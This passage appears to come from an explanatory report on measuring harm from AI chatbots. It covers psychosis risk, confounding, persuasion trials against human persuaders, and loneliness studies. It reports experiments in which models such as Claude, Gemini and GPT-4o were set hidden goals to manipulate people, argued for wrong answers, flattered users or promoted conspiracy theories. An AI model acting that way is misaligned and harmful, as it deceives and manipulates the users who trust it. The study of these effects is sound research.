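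Even perfect chat logs may not show whether a chatbot caused someone's harm, because vulnerable people may simply use chatbots more. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, using a questionnaire that screens for early symptoms of psychosis but can't diagnose it. High scorers were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot. Among those who had, 22.0% of high scorers used one several times a day, compared with 9.9% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to see the chatbot as a friend or therapist.

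This difference could make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. Suppose that 1% of high scorers and 0.1% of low scorers become psychotic each year, whether or not they use chatbots. High scorers make up 47% of the frequent users in the survey but only 26% of the rest. Frequent users would therefore have a yearly rate of about 0.52%, compared with 0.33% for other users, which is about 57% higher.

A cohort study could reduce the problem by measuring people's risk first, following them for years, and comparing frequent and infrequent AI users who started with similar risk scores. It would need to be very large, because only about 27 in 100,000 people would develop a new psychotic disorder each year. Recruiting people with high scores would yield more cases from fewer participants, but some participants might already be in the early stages of illness.

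Buck and Maheux asked about chatbot use and symptoms at the same time, so their survey can't show which came first. Frequent use may have raised some people's symptom scores, or people with early symptoms may have turned to the chatbot for company.

### What adjustment did to the link between hallucinogens and psychosis

Epidemiologists call it confounding when something else, such as an existing vulnerability, affects both the exposure and the illness. Research on hallucinogens shows how much confounding can matter. A study of American insurance claims from 2015 to 2019, summarised by Physicians Postgraduate Press, compared people hospitalised because of hallucinogens with people hospitalised because of other drugs. Between 30 days and six months later, 16.4% of the hallucinogen group had a psychosis diagnosis, compared with 6.6% of the others.

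The groups had been just as different beforehand. A psychotic disorder was already on record for 19.2% of the hallucinogen group and 6.3% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly diagnoses occur in two groups, was 1.22 before adjustment. After the researchers adjusted for clinical history and other characteristics, it fell to 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.00) and was no longer statistically significant.

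This doesn't show that hallucinogens are safe, because the comparison group had taken other drugs, including stimulants, which can also cause psychosis. If hallucinogens had caused some of the earlier psychotic disorders, adjusting for those disorders would also hide part of the harm. Researchers in Ontario avoided that problem by excluding everyone with a history of psychosis, and they still found a higher risk of schizophrenia-type disorders after emergency visits involving hallucinogens (Gotkine, 2024, *Risk for Schizophrenia Increased With ED Visits Involving Hallucinogen Use*). But someone with no recorded psychosis may already have been ill. Physicians Postgraduate Press notes that early symptoms can appear years before a diagnosis, so claims data often can't show whether the drug use or the illness came first.

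A chatbot study would face the same difficulties and have less information. Insurance claims at least record that a drug was involved in an admission, but most medical records contain nothing about chatbots.

### Comparing a person's own weeks

Researchers can compare each person with themselves at another time. Bots, Brown and colleagues explain in *Core Concepts* (2025) that this removes the influence of any stable differences between people, such as genes, even if nobody has measured them.

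Suppose researchers have chat logs from 100 patients whose psychosis began suddenly. They compare each patient's chatbot use in the week before the first symptoms with a week three months earlier. Sixty patients used the chatbot about equally in both weeks, so they don't affect the result. Thirty used it heavily only in the week before they fell ill, and ten only in the earlier week. The odds of falling ill would appear to be three times higher after a week of heavy use. A tendency towards magical thinking couldn't explain that, because each patient had the same tendency in both weeks.

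The method has already helped assess one possible cause of Ms. A's illness, the stimulant methylphenidate. Some studies that compared people who took the drug with people who didn't found more psychotic events among those who took it. But doctors prescribe it for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and patients with the disorder may have a higher risk anyway. *Methylphenidate and the risk of psychosis in adolescents and young adults*, a Hong Kong study that compared periods within the same children and adolescents, found no increase during treatment. *Treatment with psychostimulants and atomoxetine in people with psychotic disorders* used Swedish records of 479 people with a history of psychosis. It found that the rate of psychotic events in the 12 weeks after starting methylphenidate was 0.95 times the rate in the 12 weeks before (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.30). These results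 make the stimulant a less convincing explanation for Ms. A's illness, though the Swedish study's interval allows for a 30% increase and the study wasn't about people who had also gone without sleep.

The method doesn't control for other things that change over time. Someone may sleep badly, lose a job or start taking drugs in the same week that he begins talking to a chatbot all night. Heavy use may also be an early symptom of the illness. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who described Ms. A, told UCSF about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. In the invented example, some of the 30 patients may have used chatbots heavily because they were already falling ill. Dated logs would help if they showed ordinary conversations until heavy use began and strange ideas only afterwards, but early symptoms don't always show in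 what people type.

*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* adds that the method works best for brief exposures and sudden outcomes. It might suit a manic episode that followed three nights of chatbot use, but it would be a poor choice for a delusion that developed over six months of daily use, because there may be no unexposed period close enough for a fair comparison.

No published study seems to have applied these designs to chatbots and new psychosis. UCSF and Stanford researchers plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, which could at least establish the order of events. Hamilton Morrin has a project at the South London and Maudsley mental health service to search anonymised records for mentions of chatbots and review a set of patients with psychosis for signs of a link. Like the Danish and Vanderbilt searches, it can only find chatbot use that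 staff recorded.

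## Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders and other sources

Researchers can randomly assign people to be persuaded by an AI, a human or another source. With large groups, random assignment makes it unlikely that an existing illness or a bad week explains a difference between them, whereas either could explain the harm described in case reports and chat logs. But researchers can't deliberately cause serious harm such as a psychotic episode, so the harm in these experiments has to be trivial or imaginary.

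An experiment can measure what AI adds to the persuaders people already meet only if it has a human comparison arm, a group that hears from human persuaders instead of the AI under test. Few studies have one. Most compare a chatbot with written information or with another chatbot.

### AI against human persuaders

The study closest to a real crime concerns romance-baiting, in which fraudsters build a friendship or romance by text over several weeks, then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and kept up friendly conversations with them, mostly from scripts. The other 13% included the managers who took the money. Software might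 take over the routine conversation, but the 87% figure covers only one division and doesn't measure how much of this work software already does.

Their paper, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, also reports an experiment on the friendly conversations. For a week, 22 volunteers from a university's community and networks texted with two partners, a person and an AI agent, believing both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human operators persuaded 18%. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

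These percentages correspond to 10 and 4 of the 22 people. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human operators. Because every volunteer met both partners, the strength of the evidence also depends on how many complied with only one of them. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, six complied only with the AI and none only with the human. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If one of the four complied only with the human, that figure rises to 7%. The experiment is decent evidence that an AI can match a lightly trained person at this task, but it can't establish that AI is two and a half times as effective.

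The human operators were people from a university with six hours of training, not fraudsters, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real operators have months of practice and a desperate need to succeed. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human recommended a puzzle app. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew, so those who remained may have been unusually fond of chatting. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas most targets of a real scam never reply, and the experiment doesn't test whether AI would change how many do.

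Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with stronger incentives, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which is often cited under Philipp Schoenegger's name. They recruited 1,242 people online. Some took a ten-question quiz, with a reward for correct answers. Others earned money by persuading quiz takers to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, did the persuading for another group, and a fifth of quiz takers worked alone.

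When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human persuader did. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. But people also choose wrong answers without any help, so interpreting these results requires comparing them with those of the group who worked alone.

| Condition | Wrong answers per 100 | Difference from working alone |
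|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30 | |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 38 | +8 |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 45 | +15 |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 22 | −8 |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 18 | −12 |

Claude's deception caused almost twice as many additional wrong answers as a person's. It added 15 wrong answers per 100 compared with working alone, but only about 7 compared with meeting a human deceiver. Marginal risk therefore depends on how common each alternative is. If one quiz taker in ten would otherwise have met a human deceiver and the rest would have worked alone, Claude would add an average of about 14 wrong answers per 100.

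Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its advantage shrank by about one point with each question, mostly when it argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. These quiz takers then followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People can learn to distrust a chatbot when they know enough to spot its errors, but a user who has asked it about a secret bloodline or a message from the dead may have no way to spot them.

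The reasons for Claude's advantage are uncertain. It wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote about 14. It also used more words such as "completely". A statistical analysis linked these words to part of its success, but they may only accompany something else that persuades people. Paid volunteers who write 14 words per question are also a poor proxy for a guru or a professional fraudster.

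A second experiment compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first. DeepSeek had no significant advantage overall (62.6% against 59.3%), but it did better than people when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). AI's advantage over human persuaders therefore depends on which model and which people are compared.

### AI against static text

The largest experiments on AI manipulation did not include human persuaders. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared conversations with Gemini 3 Pro to sets of information cards. Their definition of manipulation requires a deliberate attempt to bypass a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They treat the attempt as harmful even if it fails, and they measure this process separately from any harmful outcome.

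The participants lived in Britain, the United States or India. Depending on the study, they considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a stable fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Chance put each person in one of three groups:

- *Explicit steering.* The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as moving the person towards the risky fund, and instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics.
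- *Non-explicit steering.* The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive the person or invent misinformation.
- *Cards.* Participants read short arguments that favoured one side.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could commit some of their bonus money, for example by donating it to a campaign or staking it on their investment plan. Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread.

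### From an odds ratio to extra people per 100

In the finance studies, 435 people in the card group initially preferred the fund that the cards argued against, and 153 of them (35.2%) changed their preference. With explicit steering, 327 out of 502 (65.1%) did so.

The odds of an event are the number of people it happened to divided by the number it didn't happen to. The odds of switching were 153 ÷ 282 = 0.54 with the cards and 327 ÷ 175 = 1.87 with the AI. Dividing the second by the first gives the odds ratio, 3.44. People were 1.85 times as likely to switch with the AI as with the cards (65.1% versus 35.2%). The odds ratio is larger because it compares odds rather than probabilities.

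The correct conversion starts from the rate in the comparison group:

1. Turn the rate into odds: 0.352 ÷ (1 − 0.352) = 0.543.
2. Multiply by the odds ratio: 0.543 × 3.44 = 1.87.
3. Turn the result back into a rate: 1.87 ÷ (1 + 1.87) = 0.651.

The rate rose from 35.2% to 65.1%, which is about 30 extra people per 100, or 1.85 times as many. The same odds ratio, 3.44, would add far fewer people if the event were rarer. For example, if only one person in 100 would switch after reading the cards, it would raise that number to 3.4, or 2.4 extra people per 100.

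The table shows this conversion for two of the outcomes. Each entry gives the odds ratio relative to the cards, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets, followed by the extra people per 100.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched sides** | | |
| Finance | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51), +30 | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98), +27 |
| Public policy | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69), +18 | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35), +14 |
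| Health | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82), +9 | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02), −6 |
| **Committed money** | | |
| Finance | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81), +10 | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63), +8 |
| Public policy | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58), +3 | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58), +3 |
| Health | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53), +1 | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36), 0 |

The effect on money was much smaller than the effect on opinions in every domain, and it was clearly above zero only in finance. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the odds ratio for a changed opinion to a serious outcome such as losing one's savings.

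The increase of 30 people per 100 also applies only to people who began on the opposite side, not to all users. Switching did not necessarily hurt those who switched, since the AI argued for the stable fund in some conversations and the risky fund in others.

The reassuring health results may partly reflect unusually persuasive cards. The health cards imitated reviews by people who had tried the supplements, and 46% of readers on the opposite side switched, compared with 35% in finance. A chatbot may be equally persuasive on two subjects yet outperform only the weaker set of cards. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, possibly because of its safety training. Pooling the results also obscures large differences between countries. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in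 22 of 24 comparisons.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the AI's replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. Despite this gap, none of the four outcomes in the policy studies differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. In finance, the only significant difference was in how many people became surer of what they already believed. In health, explicit steering changed more opinions than non-explicit steering but made no significant difference to how many people committed money.

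Within the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Attacks on another group and attempts to make the person doubt sources such as the news were associated with more. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because the model may have used fear more when someone was already resisting. The language model that identified the tactics was also unreliable in difficult cases, agreeing with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately hard set, although it was 95% accurate on clear examples.

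A developer therefore can't assume that a model using fewer manipulative tactics will change fewer minds. Reducing the tactics is still worthwhile if manipulation is wrong in itself. The studies had no honest, neutral chatbot for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of a lively conversation with a chatbot that argues for a position.

### Manipulative AI against neutral AI

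*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a manipulative chatbot with a neutral one. Each of the 233 participants faced three imaginary decisions, either about purchases or emotional problems such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap product with endless subscription fees. Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The neutral version tried to help them. The manipulative version had the hidden goal of moving them towards a harmful option.

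The paper's abstract says participants moved towards harmful options in 62.3% of financial decisions with the manipulative version and 35.8% with the neutral one. The results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, so the gap is either 27 or 33 percentage points. For emotional decisions, both give 42.3% and 12.8%. A third version of the chatbot, given both a hidden goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, did no better than the one with only a hidden goal. This fits the DeepMind finding that more tactics don't reliably bring more success.

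Part of the gap exists because the neutral version helped people, moving them towards the good option in 31.7% of financial decisions, compared with 5.3% for the manipulative version. Nobody made the decisions without AI, so the experiment can't show how much worse off the manipulated people were than they would have been without it. It estimates the harm that a developer could prevent by removing the hidden goal. The measure of harm also includes people who switched from one harmful option to another and may have been no worse off.

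Most participants didn't seem to notice the manipulation. In the financial group, 86.8% of those given the manipulative version described it as helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

Few ordinary chatbots have a hidden goal of selling their users something, but many flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) examined advice about personal conflicts. Eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments, participants who received sycophantic advice became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than participants who received less flattering advice. They still rated the sycophantic advice as better and trusted its source more.

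This experiment is the most relevant to chatbots that nobody directs, because the harm comes from ordinary agreement. Participants may have become a little more stubborn when they were right, or missed a chance to apologise when they were wrong, but neither is close to a delusion. The comparison with people covers only the advice itself. The experiments on the advice's effects compare one AI with another, so they can't show whether a friend who always takes your side would do less damage. Users' preference for flattery suggests why competition between companies might not remove it.

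### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

AI persuasion can also prevent harm. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Participants who talked to the AI about something unrelated hardly changed their minds.

Old conspiracy theories are easier for an AI to rebut because its training data already contains the rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested new ones in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited 472 people who suspected a conspiracy within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 more after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some talked to an AI that tried to reduce their belief, some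 read a list of the known facts, and the rest talked to an AI about another subject.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' belief in their own theories fell by 7.0 points more after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated one in the Trump experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. The debunking conversation also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. It therefore seems that reading the facts lowered belief by only about a point and that most of the drop came from the conversation. In the Trump experiment, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on questions and on reminders that unanswered questions don't prove a plot.

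The evidence is mixed on whether the benefit spread to later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on his property. Participants who had earlier talked to the debunking AI were less likely to believe that the truth about this second incident would be hidden from most people. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting in Michigan, but general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower after a month.

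It is harder to estimate from these results how many harms AI would avert. The researchers recruited and paid people to hear the argument, whereas a believer at home might never ask a chatbot to change his mind. Weakening a belief also may not prevent any harm. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation didn't reduce support for political violence, but that support was already very low.

### Talking people into them

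In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four studies with a total of 3,996 American participants. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. The first study used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, but the difference in size could easily be due to chance. Safeguards hardly mattered for this model, since the standard GPT-4o still made the case for the conspiracy in 97% of conversations, and belief rose by 11.9 points.

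The average change was equal in both directions, but arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for it moved only 7% that far. When the AI argued for a theory, it more often persuaded people that there might be something in it than turned them into firm believers. If harm comes mainly from firm believers, comparing averages makes the two directions look more alike than they are. However, participants rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative.

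Given a simple instruction to use only accurate arguments, the AI raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for the theory, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against it. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. Whether AI increases or reduces this kind of harm therefore depends heavily on the model and its instructions, so an estimate from GPT-4o in 2024 may already be wrong for the chatbots people use now.

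Costello and colleagues also corrected the false claims before participants left. Belief then dropped by 19.2 points in the first study, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but participants heard the correction within minutes, from a source they had just been talking to, along with an admission that the AI had misled them. Someone who spends a month developing a theory with a chatbot gets no such correction or admission.

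### Short, harmless tasks and lasting harm

Laboratory results may overstate lasting harm because the setting makes people easy to influence. Participants have agreed to pay attention, and they usually have no friend with them to warn that an offer sounds like a scam. The subject is often something they have no strong views about, such as an invented investment fund. They also have little to lose. A person who installs a free app to please a new acquaintance may still refuse to send that acquaintance £5,000, and the DeepMind studies found that people's decisions about money were harder to influence than their opinions, even when the sum was a few dollars. Some participants may also guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly.

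The same studies may understate harm because they leave out the people most likely to suffer it. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness, and Gressel and colleagues screened for severe distress, so people like Ms. A were unlikely to take part. A ten-turn conversation also gives a user little time to become attached, lose sleep or drift away from friends. The week-long study came closest to showing these effects, and one volunteer described the AI's company as "almost addictive".

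Repetition could change the result in either direction. Suppose one conversation raises a belief by 10 points, and half of the remaining effect disappears each day. After four days, less than one point is left, and a researcher might reasonably call the effect temporary. But a user who had the same conversation every night would soon be about 20 points above the starting level after each one. If only a fifth disappeared each day, the figure would approach 50. These figures assume that every conversation works as well as the first. Later conversations might work less well, as Claude's falling success in the quiz suggests, or better, if the user grows to trust the chatbot.

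Nobody knows whether false beliefs from a chatbot would fade faster or slower than helpful corrections do, and researchers can't easily find out because they have to correct the harmful beliefs they create. Costello, Pennycook and Rand could leave a useful correction in place and check two months later whether it had lasted, but researchers can't ethically leave a thousand people believing a falsehood for that long. The evidence on how long effects last therefore comes mostly from experiments in which AI helped people.

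## Estimating the effects of scale, availability and personalization

The experiments described so far measure what one conversation, or at most a week of them, does to the people who take part. An estimate for a whole population also needs to include how many people have such conversations and how often:

Expected harm = people reached × encounters per person × harm per encounter

Scale affects the first factor, because software can talk to more people than any group of humans can. Availability affects the second, because a chatbot can reply at any hour and for as long as the user wants. Personalization affects the third if replies that draw on the user's history do more damage than generic ones. Together, the three factors give gross harm, so an estimate of marginal risk still has to subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

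An invented comparison shows how the factors can offset one another. A guru meets 1,000 people 50 times each, and one encounter in 1,000 does serious harm, which makes 50 cases. A chatbot has 100 conversations with each of 10 million people, and one conversation in 10 million does serious harm, which makes 100 cases. The chatbot harms twice as many people even though the guru is 10,000 times more dangerous per encounter.

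### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that each encounter carries the same average risk, regardless of who has it and how many they have had before. Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of a million are vulnerable, and that each conversation has a 1% chance of harming a vulnerable person and no chance of harming anyone else. A trial that gave everyone one conversation would find 100 cases, or 0.0001 per encounter.

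If everyone then had 300 conversations a year, the formula would predict 30,000 cases, three times the number of vulnerable people. The chance that a vulnerable person escapes harm in all 300 conversations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so about 9,500 people would be harmed. After the first few months, most conversations would be with people who had already been harmed or were never at risk.

The formula can also underestimate the number of cases. If the vulnerable people still have 300 conversations each but everyone else has only 30, the average falls to 32.7 and the formula predicts 3,270 cases, although the true number is still about 9,500. Underestimation is probably the more relevant error for chatbots, because young Americans with early signs of psychosis use them more often than their peers do. Applying the formula to each group separately avoids such errors, but it requires knowing who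 the vulnerable people are and how much they use chatbots.

Risk per encounter may also change with repetition. In the quiz experiment, people who could spot Claude's errors learned to distrust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments with psychology students. Students who got feedback after each conversation came to rely more on good assistants than on bad ones. Reliance did not change systematically among those who got no feedback, so repetition alone may not protect people.

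### How many people each source reaches

Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users never discuss anything with it that could lead to a delusion. Use for companionship, social interaction or emotional support is more relevant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of the 2,028 British adults they surveyed had used AI in these ways in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. If the sample is typical, that 4% represents about 2.2 million British adults. The true figure may be lower, because the participants had signed up online for a study that involved talking to an AI.

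The figures for the scam worker and the news programme below are rough estimates.

| Source | People reached | Kind of contact |
|---|---|---|
| One scam worker | A few dozen at a time | Private conversation |
| One est training | About 250 | Group sessions over two weekends |
| Unification Church centres in Britain, 1979 | At least 8,000 | A visit to a centre |
| A leading American evening news programme | About 8 million a night | One-way broadcast |
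| AI for companionship or support, Britain | About 2.2 million a day | Private conversation |
| ChatGPT, worldwide | 1.2 billion a week | Private conversation, mostly about other things |

Only a chatbot can hold millions of private conversations at once, many of them with people at a vulnerable age. Gavin's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND figures showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, use generative AI for mental health advice.

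All these conversations also depend on a handful of models. A bad update to a popular chatbot reaches all its users within days, whereas a guru who becomes more extreme affects only their own followers. The yearly harm from chatbots could therefore vary a lot, and an average from years without a major incident could badly underestimate the risk, as an average from the years before Jonestown would have for cults.

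### If scam conversations become ten times cheaper

The scale of fraud depends on money. Suppose a scam operation spends $10,000 a month on 1,000 conversations. One target in 100 pays, and the average payment is $5,000, so the operation takes $50,000 from ten victims. Software then cuts the cost of a conversation from $10 to $1. The table adds the remaining obstacles one at a time.

| Situation | Victims per month | Money taken |
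|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | $50,000 |
| Ten times as many conversations, with no other limits | 100 | $500,000 |
| Only 4,000 people answer the first message | 40 | $200,000 |
| The 3,000 additional people are half as likely to pay | 25 | $125,000 |
| The human closers, who talk victims through the payment, can handle only 20 | 20 | $100,000 |
| Banks freeze the operation's accounts after $80,000 | 16 | $80,000 |

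Conversations are ten times cheaper, but victims lose only 1.6 times as much. The operation has no reason to pay for conversations that don't bring in money, so it would probably keep much of the saving as profit.

Labour costs also limit how many scams an operation can run. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues described, 87% of the staff kept up friendly conversations. If every worker cost the same and software cut the cost of these conversations to a tenth, the division could run about 4.6 times as many scams for the same wages. Even if the conversations cost nothing, paying the other 13% of the staff would limit it to about 7.7 times as many.

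These limits can also loosen. Cryptocurrency already lets fraudsters avoid many bank controls, and a cloned voice might replace the person who closes the deal. Cheaper conversations change who is worth targeting. If one person in 500 in a poor neighbourhood would pay $1,000, each conversation there brings in $2 on average, which is unprofitable when a conversation costs $10 but profitable when it costs $1. Losses among people whom fraudsters used to ignore are likely to be additional harm.

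An experiment could isolate the effect of scale by varying only the number of people contacted. Researchers would send the same harmless imitation of a scam to 1% of households in some randomly chosen towns and 20% in others, once per household. If the reply rate were lower in the heavily contacted towns, perhaps because neighbours had warned one another, harm would grow more slowly than the number of people contacted. For a chatbot that nobody directs, the nearest equivalent is to release a new product in randomly chosen regions first and compare hospital admissions with those in the other regions, although it is too late to do this for chatbots in general.

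### Trials that assign people to use a chatbot

The best-known long trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. But every group used a chatbot, so the season or another outside influence could explain both changes.

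News reports often cite a different result, that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they didn't assign how long each person used ChatGPT. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and then talked to ChatGPT more.

A similar problem affects the comparison between voice and text. At equal amounts of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the expressive voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 by text). Matching people at six minutes a day therefore compares average voice users with unusually keen text users, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

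Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of a chatbot's warmth by altering a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. About 2,000 people talked to a version of it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, but their users were 6 points out of 100 sadder when each week's conversations ended. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Another 1,506 people had only one session, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-session or four-week study, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of repeated use.

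Other trials included people who didn't use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat daily with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the two groups, 183 people in total, did not differ overall in social health or loneliness after 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

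In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting another new student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students felt less negative after talking to Sam.

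Earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, however, found that a session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than watching YouTube videos. The two findings are compatible if a chatbot improves someone's mood for an hour without making them less lonely two weeks later.

None of these trials found that moderate use did serious harm, but participants had very little exposure. The average participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over the month, and the heaviest user about 13 hours. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) mentions a man who became convinced over a 300-hour conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. The trials can't show what that much use does to people.

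### People who choose to use one

Studies of people who choose to use chatbots include the heavy users that the trials lack, but they can't easily separate the chatbot's effect from people's reasons for using it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with people. But people who were withdrawing from their friends for other reasons may also have kept using the service. Only 439 of the original users answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about the people who dropped out.

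In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Among participants who preferred the AI, those who got it rated the conversation much higher than those who talked to a person. Among those who preferred a human, the AI had no clear advantage except in satisfaction. The AI's replies were equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference came from the participants.

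Trials that assign people to use a companion may therefore underestimate its effects, both good and bad, on people who choose to use one. If a companion strongly affects the one person in ten who would have chosen it and does nothing to the rest, the average effect in a trial that assigns it to everyone will be a tenth of the effect on those who would have chosen it.

Talking to an AI also seems to make people more likely to choose one again. After a five-minute conversation with the AI, 70% of participants said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Encounters per person may therefore rise over time even if the product doesn't change.

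To isolate the effect of availability, researchers could recruit people who already use a chatbot for several hours a day and cap sessions at 30 minutes for a random half of them. Everyone would keep the same model and memory settings. The researchers would compare the two groups' sleep, time with other people and strength of unusual beliefs. They would have to check whether people with the cap moved to another chatbot. A cap might also hurt someone who has nobody else to talk to at night, so the researchers should measure that harm too.

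### Tailored messages

Tailoring messages used to be expensive because, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains, a campaign had to profile each person and then write a message to suit them. A language model can write the message for almost nothing, so tailoring could be worthwhile even if it makes messages only slightly more persuasive.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), did find a small gain from personalization. In it, 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 models. Some models were given each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others were trained on personal data such as age and party. Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than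 one point. Instructing the model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, over five times as much. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

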